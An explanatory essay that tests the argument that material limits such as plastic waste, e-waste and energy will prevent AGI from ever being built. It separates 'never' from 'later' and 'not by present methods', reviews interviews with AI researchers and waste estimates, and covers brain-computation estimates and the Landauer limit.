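# Resource limits as an argument that artificial general intelligence will never be built

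## What the argument claims and who has made it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do all or nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Researchers disagree about when such a system might appear, and some people think it never will. One reason they give is that humanity is already running into the limits of what the Earth can supply and absorb, with plastic waste as one example, so nobody is likely ever to build a technology as demanding as AGI. The usual reply is that people have met such limits before and overcome them through innovation.

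In that short form neither the argument nor the reply is easy to judge, because each leaves its working parts out of sight. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity is already hitting material limits.
2. Building AGI needs more of the things that those limits restrict.
3. People will not lift the limits, or find a way round them, in time.
4. So AGI is unlikely ever to exist.

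A reader can accept premise 1 and still reject the conclusion, because premise 1 is about the world economy, not AI. Premise 2 connects the two, but the conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same limit. If premise 1 is true of plastic in the sea and premise 2 is true of electricity, the conclusion does not follow. I suspect the argument is persuasive partly because readers move from a general sense that the planet is under strain to the belief that AI developers face a shortage of some particular thing they need.

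Premise 2 can also be read indirectly. Even if AI never used a resource, a limit on it could stop AGI by damaging industry so badly that nobody could keep making advanced chips. The best-known work in this tradition is the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, whose computer model produced industrial decline in several runs. The indirect reading is a much larger claim than the direct one and needs different evidence.

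The usual reply applies to premise 3, where the argument depends most on the phrase "in time". If the world stays rich and industrial, AGI has no deadline, and a limit that people lift in 2090 will only have delayed it until then. The phrase supports "never" only if a society that fails to build AGI by some date loses the ability to build it at all.

The argument also requires all three premises to be true. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80 per cent, premise 2 the same probability if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 the same if both are true should put the chance that all three are true at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or only about 51 per cent.

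### Sources, sinks and the units of computing

"Material limits" covers both source limits and sink limits. A source limit is a shortage of something taken from nature or industry, such as transformers for a company's data centre. A sink limit is a shortage of places to put waste, such as plastic or carbon dioxide, without serious harm. The air can take more carbon dioxide, for example, but this warms the climate.

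A shortage of raw materials stops production directly, as when a cable factory has no copper. But a factory that is filling a river with waste can keep producing until laws or prices stop it, or until the harm grows large enough to damage production itself. Societies can exceed the environment's capacity to absorb waste for decades, and suffer for it, while output keeps rising.

People also often confuse stock with flow. A stock is the total amount available, and a flow is the amount that producers can deliver per year. If a mine holds 10 million tonnes of copper and its equipment lifts 200,000 tonnes a year, the copper will last fifty years at that rate, but the mine cannot supply a buyer who wants 300,000 tonnes this year. The problem behind headlines about a resource "running out" is often a flow that cannot grow fast enough, rather than an exhausted stock.

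Many resources are scarce at once, but usually only one, called the binding constraint, limits output at a given time. A company with chips for ten data centres and electricity for six can run only six, and more chips will not help until it finds more power. Premise 2 therefore requires showing both that a resource is scarce and that its scarcity is what holds AI back.

Computing has units of its own. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, for example a single multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model, as distinct from the compute used to run it afterwards. Take 10,000 processors that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute comes to

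10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP.

A thousand processors would reach the same total in 1,000 days. Few developers would wait that long, so a shortage of processors is a real handicap, but its first effect is to lengthen the job.

With these terms in hand it is possible to say what kind of evidence bears on which premise.

| Evidence about | Premise | Why it bears there |
|---|---|---|
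| Plastic waste | 1 and 2 | The limit may be real and still have little to do with AI |
| The energy and computing that general intelligence needs | 2 | It fixes how much "more" AGI requires |
| Supplies of electricity, chips and minerals | 1 and 2 | AI does use these, so a shortage could hold it back directly |
| Progress in chips and algorithms | 3 | Better hardware and methods reduce the amount needed |
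| Past predictions of shortage | 3 | They give a record of how often people found a way round |
| Industrial decline | 2 and 3 | It is the indirect route, and it would supply the missing deadline |

### "Never", "later" and "not by present methods"

People who doubt AGI because of resource limits may mean that it will never be built, that it will be built later than enthusiasts expect, or that present methods will not produce it. To distinguish these claims, let N be the least amount of some scarce resource that any possible method would need to produce AGI, and let P be the amount that present methods would need. Let S(t) be the amount that developers could have devoted to the task by year t.

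- "Never" means that S(t) stays below N in every future year.
- "Later" means that S(t) stays below N until some year that falls after the expected one, and then reaches it.
- "Not by present methods" means that S(t) stays below P in every future year.

The least compute that any possible method would need (N) can be far smaller than what present methods would need (P), and it can't be larger, because present methods are among the possible ones. Suppose that present methods would need 10^32 FLOP, that the world can never supply more than 10^30, and that some method nobody has yet thought of would need 10^27. Then artificial general intelligence could not be built by present methods but could be built by the undiscovered one. To show that it will never be built, a sceptic has to show that no better method exists, or at least that nobody will find one. Evidence about how much compute today's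 systems need cannot show that by itself.

If resource limits only mean that AGI will be built later, then it is false that it will never be built. Suppose that AGI needs a total of 10^30 FLOP and that developers expected to add 10^29 a year, so that they would finish in ten years. If an electricity shortage cuts that rate to a tenth, they would need a hundred years. (No real project would run one calculation for a century; the example only shows the effect of a limit on the rate of computation.) The ninety-year delay would upset almost every plan that anyone has made about AI, but AGI would still be built.

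Two kinds of evidence could support the claim that AGI will never be built. The first would show that N exceeds everything that could ever be available, even after substitution (replacing a scarce input with another input or with a method that needs less of it). The second would show that supply will peak below N and never recover because the industrial base declines permanently. A shortage in the coming decade would not establish either, though it might be the first sign of a permanent decline.

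Calling AGI "unlikely" does not justify the inference either, because an event can be very unlikely in any given decade and still be likely in the long run. If AGI had a 2 per cent chance of arriving in every decade, regardless of what had happened before, the chance of its arriving within five centuries would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Real chances would not stay constant, and a collapse would drive them towards zero, but the example shows why the claim that AGI will never be built needs more support than the claim that it will not be built soon.

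### Public versions of the argument

Public statements that resemble the argument tend to stop short of its conclusion. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2024), introduced an episode on AI with Daniel Schmachtenberger by saying that he expected "energy and other limits" to arrive before the developments his guest foresaw. He immediately added that he deferred to Schmachtenberger on the subject. Even if the limits do come first, it follows that AGI will never be built only if AI development could not resume afterward, which Hagens did not claim.

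A more general version of the argument rests on physical limits. In *The future of growth*, Vinding concedes that innovation seems to keep postponing the point at which growth meets its limits, but argues that exponential growth in technology and the economy must end relatively soon. He argues partly from the theoretical limits of computation, which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated and which computing power would eventually reach if it kept doubling every two years. This is hard to dispute, but such limits rule out AGI only if AGI needs more computing power than they allow, and exponential growth could end well after computers have passed the level AGI requires.

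Other sceptics argue against scaling as a route to AGI. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on an effective altruism discussion forum, begins by noting that AI systems learn much less efficiently than people, needing by its estimate more than 2,500 times as much data or experience. It argues that forecasts of near-term AGI rely on exponential growth in training data and compute to make up the difference. The author later listed five objections, putting physical limits to scaling first, ahead of poor generalisation and the shortage of human examples for most skills.

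If all of that is right, P is enormous. But the post's main comparison is with human beings, who learn the same skills from a small fraction of the experience, which is a reason to think N is smaller than P. So the post gives good support to the claim that present methods won't produce AGI, if its premises hold, but it is closer to evidence against the claim that AGI will never be built. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers goes further than the post and argues from the physical limits of hardware that AGI will not happen.

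### What AI researchers said when asked

The nearest thing to evidence of how common the resource argument is among the people who build AI comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the other five came from outside recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) presents eleven of the conversations, six with conference authors and five with researchers chosen individually. Gates describes writing to these eleven without prior contact, paying them, and talking with each for 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom.

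Random selection does less to make a sample representative when few people reply. Gates recalled that the response rate in the conference sample was usually below 5 per cent, and thought that those who replied tended to be sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money. The group was young and mostly academic. The team estimated the median age at 30 from graduation dates. Of the 97 people, 38 were doctoral students, 87 were men and 57 worked in the United States.

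Before asking about AGI, Gates usually asked the researcher to imagine a system with the cognitive capabilities to replace all current human jobs, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", which is close to AGI as defined above. Gates described ten years of progress in deep learning up to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and asked the researcher to suppose that money, talent, better algorithms and better hardware kept coming. Gates said that this might be enough, or that the field might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?"

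This framing matters when looking for the resource argument in the answers. Respondents were asked to imagine investment and hardware gains continuing, which people who believe in material limits deny would happen. The only limit mentioned was one that a change of paradigm would overcome. Researchers could still raise doubts about energy or minerals, but nothing in the question prompted them to.

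Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point in the conversation that AGI would happen, and 30 said that it would not. Nine people said both, so 21 said only that it would never happen. Among the 73, about 32 per cent gave a date within 50 years, 40 per cent a date between 50 and 200 years away, 18 per cent a date more than 200 years away, and 28 per cent a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some people gave more than one answer.

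Nine of the researchers said that AGI would never be built but also estimated when it might arrive: two said within 50 years, three said between 50 and 200, and four said beyond 200. Gates's team checked four of the nine conversations and found that the estimate came after the denial, which suggests that these people changed their minds while talking. At least some researchers seem to have said "never" as a first reaction to a question they had not considered much, and then settled on "a very long time".

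Those who held to "never" most often explained that they could not see AGI coming from current progress in AI. In a talk on the interim results, Gates went through other reasons. Some researchers thought that people would notice the danger and stop. Some thought that human biology or human creativity was special, and others that a general intelligence would need a body, or that nobody could build one before science fully understood the brain. Gates listed no reasons to do with energy, minerals or waste. The closest thing to a material objection came when Gates asked the audience the same question. One person expected AGI very early, within ten years, but only "if climate change doesn't cause all of human collapse".

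The most common reason given for "never" only supports "not by present methods", and Gates's team seem to have noticed this. They advised anyone who discusses AGI with sceptical researchers to be ready to explain how the technical problems of current systems might not prevent AGI in the future. The reason is also dated, because the researchers were judging "current progress" in interviews that ended on 4 March 2022, almost nine months before the release of ChatGPT. None of the natural language processing researchers interviewed had put AGI less than 50 years away.

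The percentages are also less exact than they look. Gates's team reported two large weaknesses in their method. They did not ask every researcher every question, because they added some questions late and the interviewer chose others according to how interested the researcher seemed likely to be. They also described their tagging, the labelling of answers by theme that produced all the counts, as "somewhat haphazard". One person did most of it, with help and occasional corrections from the interviewer, and nobody worked blind or checked all the tags a second time. A more careful count would probably still show a wide gap where the current figures are 73 and 21, but it might change the ranking of the less common reasons for "never".

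Lukas Trötzmüller, with Gates's help, also used the interviews to write a debating aid, an interactive online guide described in *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023). The guide has five main chapters, and the first covers when generally capable AI will arrive. Each chapter opens with an argument, and readers indicate whether they agree. Those who disagree pick from a list of objections, each of which leads to a short article with possible counterarguments, and can then record whether the answer was plausible. Most of the objections and counterarguments come directly from Gates's interviews. For his own related research, reported in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller had talked to 22 people in the effective altruism movement who doubted the risk from AGI.

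A guide of this kind suits the dispute over resources, where the exchange tends to end after an objection and a stock reply, but it is a poor way to measure opinion. Trötzmüller set out to cover the arguments people mentioned most often, but in describing the guide he gives no count of objections and mentions none about resources. He had reservations about the rigour of some of the arguments, and he and Gates both worried that readers who choose from a few options and then get a page of text against their choice might only hold to it more firmly.

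## Does plastic waste limit the building of AI?

Plastic is a good first case because almost nobody disputes that the waste is a serious problem. The dispute is over whether it has anything to do with AI. Four questions help to settle that, for plastic or for any other proposed limit:

1. Is it a source limit or a sink limit?
2. Does AI development use the resource, or add to the waste?
3. What share of the total does AI account for?
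4. Through what chain of events would the limit stop the work?

The fourth question is harder to answer for a sink limit, because waste becomes an obstacle only if it leads to some further event. If AI neither uses the resource nor adds to the waste, the sceptic can only argue that the waste would limit AI indirectly, by damaging industry.

If AI uses 1 per cent of a scarce material, developers can double their use by outbidding other buyers for another 1 per cent. If it already uses 60 per cent, they can't double their use unless total supply grows. For a sink, which absorbs waste, a small share means that stopping AI would hardly relieve the problem, so governments have little reason to start with AI.

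### The test applied to plastic

Plastic waste is a sink limit, meaning that data-centre builders can buy all the plastic they want but safe ways to dispose of it are scarce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in *Plastic pollution is growing relentlessly as waste management and recycling fall short* that the world produced 460 million tonnes of plastic in 2019, twice as much as in 2000, and threw away 353 million tonnes. Of that waste, 9 per cent was recycled, 19 per cent was incinerated and 50 per cent went to landfill. The other 22 per cent escaped waste management and ended up in uncontrolled dumps, open fires, land and water, with 6.1 million tonnes reaching rivers, lakes and the sea.

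The OECD's *Policy Scenarios for Eliminating Plastic Pollution by 2040* (2024) projects that annual plastic use would grow from 435 million tonnes in 2020 to 736 million in 2040 if policies do not get stronger, with only 6 per cent coming from recycled material. The amount of plastic that people litter, dump or otherwise dispose of badly would rise from 81 to 119 million tonnes a year.

Estimates of plastic pollution vary with what researchers count. The OECD measures leakage, meaning plastic that enters land or water. Changemakr Asia's *Plastic Leakage Could Fall by More Than 95%* reports that leakage in Southeast and East Asia was 8.4 million tonnes in 2022. That was over a third of the world total, so the total must have been below about 25 million. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, uses a broader measure, and Systemiq's *Plastic pollution on track to double by 2040* gives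 Pew's result as 130 million tonnes a year now and 280 million by 2040. On either measure, the first premise of the resource argument, that humanity is already hitting material limits, holds for plastic.

AI development does use plastic, in cable insulation, circuit boards and packaging. The OECD does not count AI separately. Packaging makes up 40 per cent of plastic waste, consumer goods 12 per cent, and clothing and textiles 11 per cent. An upper bound for AI's equipment is still possible. The Basel Action Network, an environmental group that campaigns on toxic waste, expects AI data centres to discard about 2.8 million tonnes of equipment in 2030, as reported in Mediasat's *AI could generate up to 13 million tonnes of e-waste a year* (2026). If every gram of that were plastic, it would equal

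2.8 ÷ 353 = 0.8 per cent

of the plastic that people threw away in 2019. The true share must be far smaller, because servers, power equipment and cooling systems are mostly metal. The bound leaves out packaging and the plastic waste of chip factories, but these would have to be enormous to change the picture.

A sceptic has to explain how plastic in the sea could stop a company from training its next model, and there seem to be three ways. Governments or the public could respond to the waste by restricting AI or something AI needs. The waste could contaminate an input, such as the very pure water that chip factories use. Or pollution could damage society so badly that advanced industry fails, which is a question about industrial decline in general.

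### Why a full sink does not halt production

When a mine runs low, sellers raise the price of the metal and buyers who can't pay go without, but nobody charges a company for using up the sea's capacity to take plastic. Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of $200 on a tonne of packaging that washes up abroad and does $500 of damage to fisheries there. The damage exceeds the profit, but the manufacturer loses nothing by carrying on. A charge of $500 a tonne would end the production or change the packaging, if some authority had the power to impose it.

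Some waste sinks do have a price, such as landfills, whose operators charge by the tonne. When a site fills up, they can charge more or open another. But high charges also give people a reason to dump their waste for free. This is how plastic production could double between 2000 and 2019 while more than a fifth of plastic waste escaped waste management systems.

No price limits the use of the sea, so governments would have to limit it, and they have not yet agreed on how. In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly resolved to negotiate a binding treaty covering plastic from production to disposal, and planned to finish in two years. Talks in South Korea in 2024 were meant to be final but ended without a deal. Further talks in Geneva in August 2025 also failed, and the chair then resigned. *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* (Millard, 2026) describes a large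 bloc of states that wants to curb production and a smaller group of oil producers that wants to deal only with waste management. Small island states, which receive plastic that other countries threw away, oppose the oil producers.

The smaller group has been able to hold out because the talks run by consensus. Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged a rule that would have let a two-thirds majority decide. Negotiators never settled the dispute over the rule or used it to vote on the treaty text. Delegates did vote in February 2026, but only to choose a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano.

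After informal talks in Bangkok at the end of September, Cordano thought a deal was possible in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). He has since released a revised text that would exclude the production of raw plastic from the treaty. *A Gut Punch*, a December 2026 statement by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, condemns that wording as a betrayal of the treaty's original purpose. The text is informal, and the words in brackets are still in dispute. Heads of delegation are to meet again in January, before formal negotiations in Nairobi in March.

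### The waste that AI does produce

Electronic waste (e-waste) is a better candidate than plastic for a limit on building AI. Both are sink limits, but AI plainly adds to e-waste because data-centre operators replace servers every few years. Old electronics can contain lead, cadmium and mercury. The UN's *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, whose figures appear in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), put the world total at 62 million tonnes in 2022 and projected 82 million for 2030. Only 22.3 per cent of the 2022 total was officially recorded as properly collected and recycled.

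*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of AI's contribution to e-waste. It calculates that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could create a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030. A straight line through the UN figures gives roughly 765 million tonnes of e-waste worldwide over the same eleven years, so the AI share is between 0.16 and 0.65 per cent. Many people put it at about 8 per cent because they compare the 5 million tonnes from eleven years of AI with the 62 million tonnes the whole world produces in one year.

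The share is higher at the end of the period because the waste grows fast. IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns* reports that, in the most extreme case the team modelled, generative AI's waste rises from 2,600 tonnes a year in 2023 to 2.5 million in 2030. That is a nearly thousandfold increase in seven years, and the 2030 amount would make up 3 per cent of the UN's projected total.

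Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, doubts that industry could build so many servers. VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026) gives his estimate of e-waste from AI servers as 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes a year by 2030. Resource Recycling (2026) traces the difference between his estimate and that of Wang's team to three choices. Wang's team estimated the number of servers from forecasts of computing demand, while de Vries-Gao started from how many advanced AI chips the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can package. He assumed that servers last four to six years instead of three. He also objected to counting every server that runs some AI work as AI hardware, since many also do other work.

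His first correction creates a difficulty for the resource argument. The estimated waste is lower because the supply of finished chips, a source limit, holds AI back long before the waste could.

The Basel Action Network's *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (September 2026) projects 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of AI e-waste a year by 2030. Of this, 2.8 million tonnes would come from data centres, including their cooling, power and networking equipment. The remaining 5.8 to 10.3 million would be computers, phones and telecommunications equipment outside data centres that people replace early because AI has made them obsolete.

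| Estimate for 2030 | What it counts | Tonnes a year | Compared with the UN's 82 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries-Gao | AI servers | 131,000–224,800 | 0.16–0.27% |
| Wang and colleagues, extreme case | Generative-AI hardware | 2.5 million | 3% |
| Basel Action Network, data centres only | All electronic equipment in AI data centres | 2.8 million | 3.4% |
| Basel Action Network, full estimate | The same, plus other devices that people replace early | 8.6–13.1 million | 10–16% |

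The campaign group counts its estimate of AI waste as additional to the UN projection, so by its own accounting AI's share of the combined total would be 9 to 14 per cent.

The "40 to 60 times" in its headline fits a comparison with de Vries-Gao's upper figure, but the ratio to the 2.5 million tonnes from Wang's team is only about three to five. The estimate exceeds de Vries-Gao's mostly because it covers more kinds of equipment. The group estimates that servers, accelerators and racks make up 13 per cent of a data centre's electrical and mechanical equipment by mass. If they also made up 13 per cent of what data centres discard, the 2.8 million tonnes would include about 360,000 tonnes of server waste, roughly 1.6 times his 224,800. The real server portion is probably larger, because operators replace servers more often than cooling plant. The weakest part of the estimate is the devices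 outside data centres, because it is hard to know why someone bought a new phone.

These figures are all uncertain. De Vries-Gao complains that companies do not publish how many AI servers they run or how often they replace them. But this uncertainty does little to support the sceptic's argument. The highest estimate is the waste that would result if companies carried out the industry's building plans, which the consulting firm McKinsey put at nearly $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Anyone who cites 13 million tonnes a year as a sign that AI is about to hit a limit is therefore relying on a forecast in which AI keeps growing.

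The waste also piles up away from where the developers work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra, Ghana, which receives an estimated 15,000 tons of e-waste. The people who extract metals from such waste bear the health risk, so a company training a model in Texas can keep replacing its servers.

### Regulation, opposition and contamination

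Governments could charge companies for the equipment that their AI data centres discard. At a deliberately punitive rate of $10,000 a tonne, the bill for the Basel Action Network's figure of 2.8 million tonnes a year would be $28 billion. McKinsey's figure of $7 trillion for the building programme, spread over five years, is $1.4 trillion a year, so the charge would add 2 per cent to the programme's cost.

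Operators would also find ways to pay less for their waste. Wang's team calculated that moving old servers to lighter work for one more year would cut the waste by 62 per cent in its most aggressive scenario, Resource Recycling reported. A charge on waste would therefore change how companies use their hardware well before it stopped them from buying it.

Limits on plastic would matter even less. The OECD estimates that strong policies at every stage of plastic's life cycle could cut leakage into the environment by 96 per cent by 2040 and leave world GDP 0.5 per cent lower than without them. If such policies made plastic scarce, data-centre builders could outbid the makers of disposable packaging, because plastic insulation is a tiny part of a data centre's cost.

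A ban on a chemical that chipmakers need would be more serious. The Basel Action Network expects much AI waste to contain PFAS, a group of very long-lasting synthetic chemicals that regulators want to restrict. Chipmakers use some PFAS in production, so a strict ban could affect chip manufacturing as well as waste. It would stop AI only if regulators refused any exemption for chips and chemists found no substitute. Governments and industry have replaced harmful chemicals before, including those that damaged the ozone layer.

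Waste could limit AI more strongly through public opposition, because protesters can block a site no matter how much a company is willing to pay. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) lists six barriers to the growth of AI: organised resistance, diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of training data, poor returns on investment, a shortage of energy, and pressure on companies to answer for environmental damage. The paper mentions waste as a concern but not as a separate barrier. The disputes it describes are mostly about electricity and water. In Uruguay, Google planned a data centre that would produce 86 tonnes of hazardous waste with no plan for disposing of it, but the project also needed 7.6 million litres of water during a drought.

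Even successful opposition usually only moves or delays a project. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, Ireland's grid operator has paused approvals of new data centres around Dublin until 2028 over electricity, but developers can build in other countries in the meantime. To prevent AGI permanently, opponents would have to win in every country able to build it and never lose afterwards. In that case, people would have prevented AGI by deciding against it, and waste would be at most one of their reasons.

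Contamination would be a more direct limit, since it could spoil something chip factories need, most obviously water. The factories wash silicon wafers in "ultrapure" water, and Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a figure of 37 million litres a day for one facility. Tiny pieces of plastic are now found almost everywhere, so they surely reach some of the rivers and reservoirs that supply these factories.

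Natural water has never been clean enough to make chips. It contains salts, bacteria and organic matter, which factories remove down to traces far smaller than a plastic fragment. With more plastic in the water, they would have to change filters more often. If this added a dollar to the cost of each cubic metre, the plant in the example would pay an extra $37,000 a day, or about $13.5 million a year, which is small compared with the billions it costs to build a modern chip factory. The sceptic would need evidence of a pollutant that purification cannot remove, at a concentration that ruins chips, everywhere companies could build a plant. A local water shortage is a more plausible threat than plastic in the water.

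### Plastic as a symptom

On a charitable reading, the argument treats plastic as evidence of how people handle known problems, so it doesn't depend on any of these routes. Humanity can see the damage, knows how to prevent most of it and could do so for about half a per cent of GDP, yet the treaty is more than two years late. If governments can't manage a problem this visible and cheap to fix, they will probably also fail at harder ones, until one of those failures brings down the industry that AI needs. Bhardwaj and colleagues come close to this argument when they warn of "overshoot and collapse", in which growth continues past a limit and then destroys the conditions that supported it. They argue that AI companies' responses to limits allow only temporary growth and push the damage onto others.

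The record of the plastics talks supports the claim that governments are bad at managing shared sinks. It is much weaker evidence about source limits, where the incentives are different. A company short of electricity is itself harmed by the shortage and gains from ending it, by building a power station or designing a chip that needs less power. It does not need the consent of more than 180 governments, and a few oil producers can't veto the attempt. A society that fails to keep plastic out of the sea could therefore still be very good at supplying data centres.

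The same weakness could even speed up AI. Limits on plastic have failed because producers profit while others bear the harm, and because a few countries can refuse to join. Anyone trying to slow down AI would face similar difficulties, and a government that cannot restrain the production of disposable packaging seems unlikely to restrain a far more profitable industry.

The symptom reading supports "never" only if societies usually fail to manage environmental limits, and if those failures permanently reduce industrial capacity before anyone builds AGI. Showing that societies usually fail would require a list of limits chosen without knowing how each turned out, so that it included successes as well as failures. Plastic production has kept rising alongside plastic pollution, so one limit has gone unmanaged for decades without yet causing the industrial decline the argument requires.

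## How much energy and computing does general intelligence need?

A sceptic who says "never" has to show that the least energy or computing any possible method would need is more than the world can ever supply. Nobody knows this minimum for either resource. The human brain suggests a low figure, since it already does the cognitive work that people expect of AGI. Several authors have argued for much higher figures, in one case so high that no computer could ever reach it.

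### The energy that a brain uses

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a bright LED bulb. Over the first 20 years of a life that comes to

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh).

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this much electricity costs $350. The brain also needs a body, which raises the power to about 100 watts and the total to 17.5 MWh, or $1,750. Either way, turning a newborn into an adult who can learn almost any profession takes very little energy by industrial standards.

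People often use this existence argument against claims that physics forbids advanced AI. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, the forum user hippke argued that AI could not keep improving itself exponentially, because computing requires a minimum amount of energy and each gain in intelligence takes more resources than the last. A commenter replied that there are 20-year-olds with an IQ of 200 whose brains have used about 3 MWh, so no fundamental physical limit prevents training such an intelligence with that much energy. Hippke used an AGI that draws one kilowatt as an example, and so took AGI for granted and doubted only the runaway improvement that might follow.

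A machine could be much less efficient than a brain and still be affordable. Another commenter in the same discussion said that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. That computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few countries have a minimum wage that high, so the claim holds only if electricity is cheaper, but many professionals earn more than $20 an hour.

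### How many operations match a brain

The brain's power consumption does not show how much computing it does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

His main method, which he calls mechanistic, counts the operations needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He also scaled up to the whole brain from parts whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina. A third method uses the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit on the computing required. A fourth, which he only sketched, starts from how much information the parts of the brain can exchange.

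The mechanistic method's estimate depends heavily on how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith compared several ways to model whether a neuron fires and multiplied the computation each required by 100 billion neurons.

| Model of one neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| A simple unit like those in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
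| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP per millisecond | about 10^15 |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe ions crossing the cell membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | about 10^17 |
| A deep neural network that imitates one neuron | 10^7 FLOP per millisecond | about 10^21 |
| A very detailed biophysical model | perhaps 10^10 FLOP per millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

The second row, for example, is 13 × 1,000 milliseconds × 10^11 neurons, or 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations probably contained more detail than the brain's performance requires, partly because simpler models had some success in predicting how neurons behave. His estimate for the signals passing between neurons gave a similar range, and he found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance,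 and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the small worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. A computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough links between memory and processor, to use its FLOP/s.

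Carlsmith asked what amount of computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is the useful question for the dispute over resources. The most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so the minimum needed could be well below his estimate.

At his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform roughly 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the first twenty years of life, which is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Ten thousand processors that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s could do the same amount of computing in about 17 and a half hours. If the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s instead, the same processors would take about 2,000 years, so uncertainty about neurons alone can change the estimate by a factor of a million.

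Developers have already trained models with far more than 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and those models still needed much more experience than a child does to learn a skill. If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, present methods therefore use computing less efficiently than a brain does. Carlsmith stressed that the right software "may be very hard to create" and did not estimate how hard. Training a model also takes much more computing than using it. One image-recognition network he mentions used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, and training it took a billion times as many.

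### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum energy cost for some computing. When a computer erases a bit, it takes a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 and leaves it in one known state. The information about which it held can't simply vanish, so the computer has to release some heat into its surroundings. The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy that this can cost:

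E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so a brain has enough power for at most

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^−21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Carlsmith's energy method uses this limit to cap the FLOP/s a computer would need to imitate the brain. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP the computer needs, the cap is 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the method's bounds, but he did not consider the method airtight. Some natural processes use little energy but take a lot of computing to simulate. For example, an accurate simulation of water flowing round a rock can take billions of operations, though the water itself does no computing.

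Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, explain that the limit applies only when a machine keeps reusing its memory and has to clear it each time. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could in principle copy information into it while giving off almost no heat, because copying onto a blank cell erases nothing. However, blanking those cells in the first place takes energy somewhere else. Real computers reuse their memory, so the limit is a fair benchmark for them.

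Current chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP, which is more than 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Part of this gap is unavoidable in this kind of chip, because a FLOP consists of many smaller logical steps. Most of the rest comes from how engineers build computers. They use signals much stronger than thermal noise, because weaker ones would produce errors. Every time a wire switches between 0 and 1, the chip turns the electrical energy stored in the wire into heat. Moving numbers between memory and processor often uses more energy than the arithmetic does.

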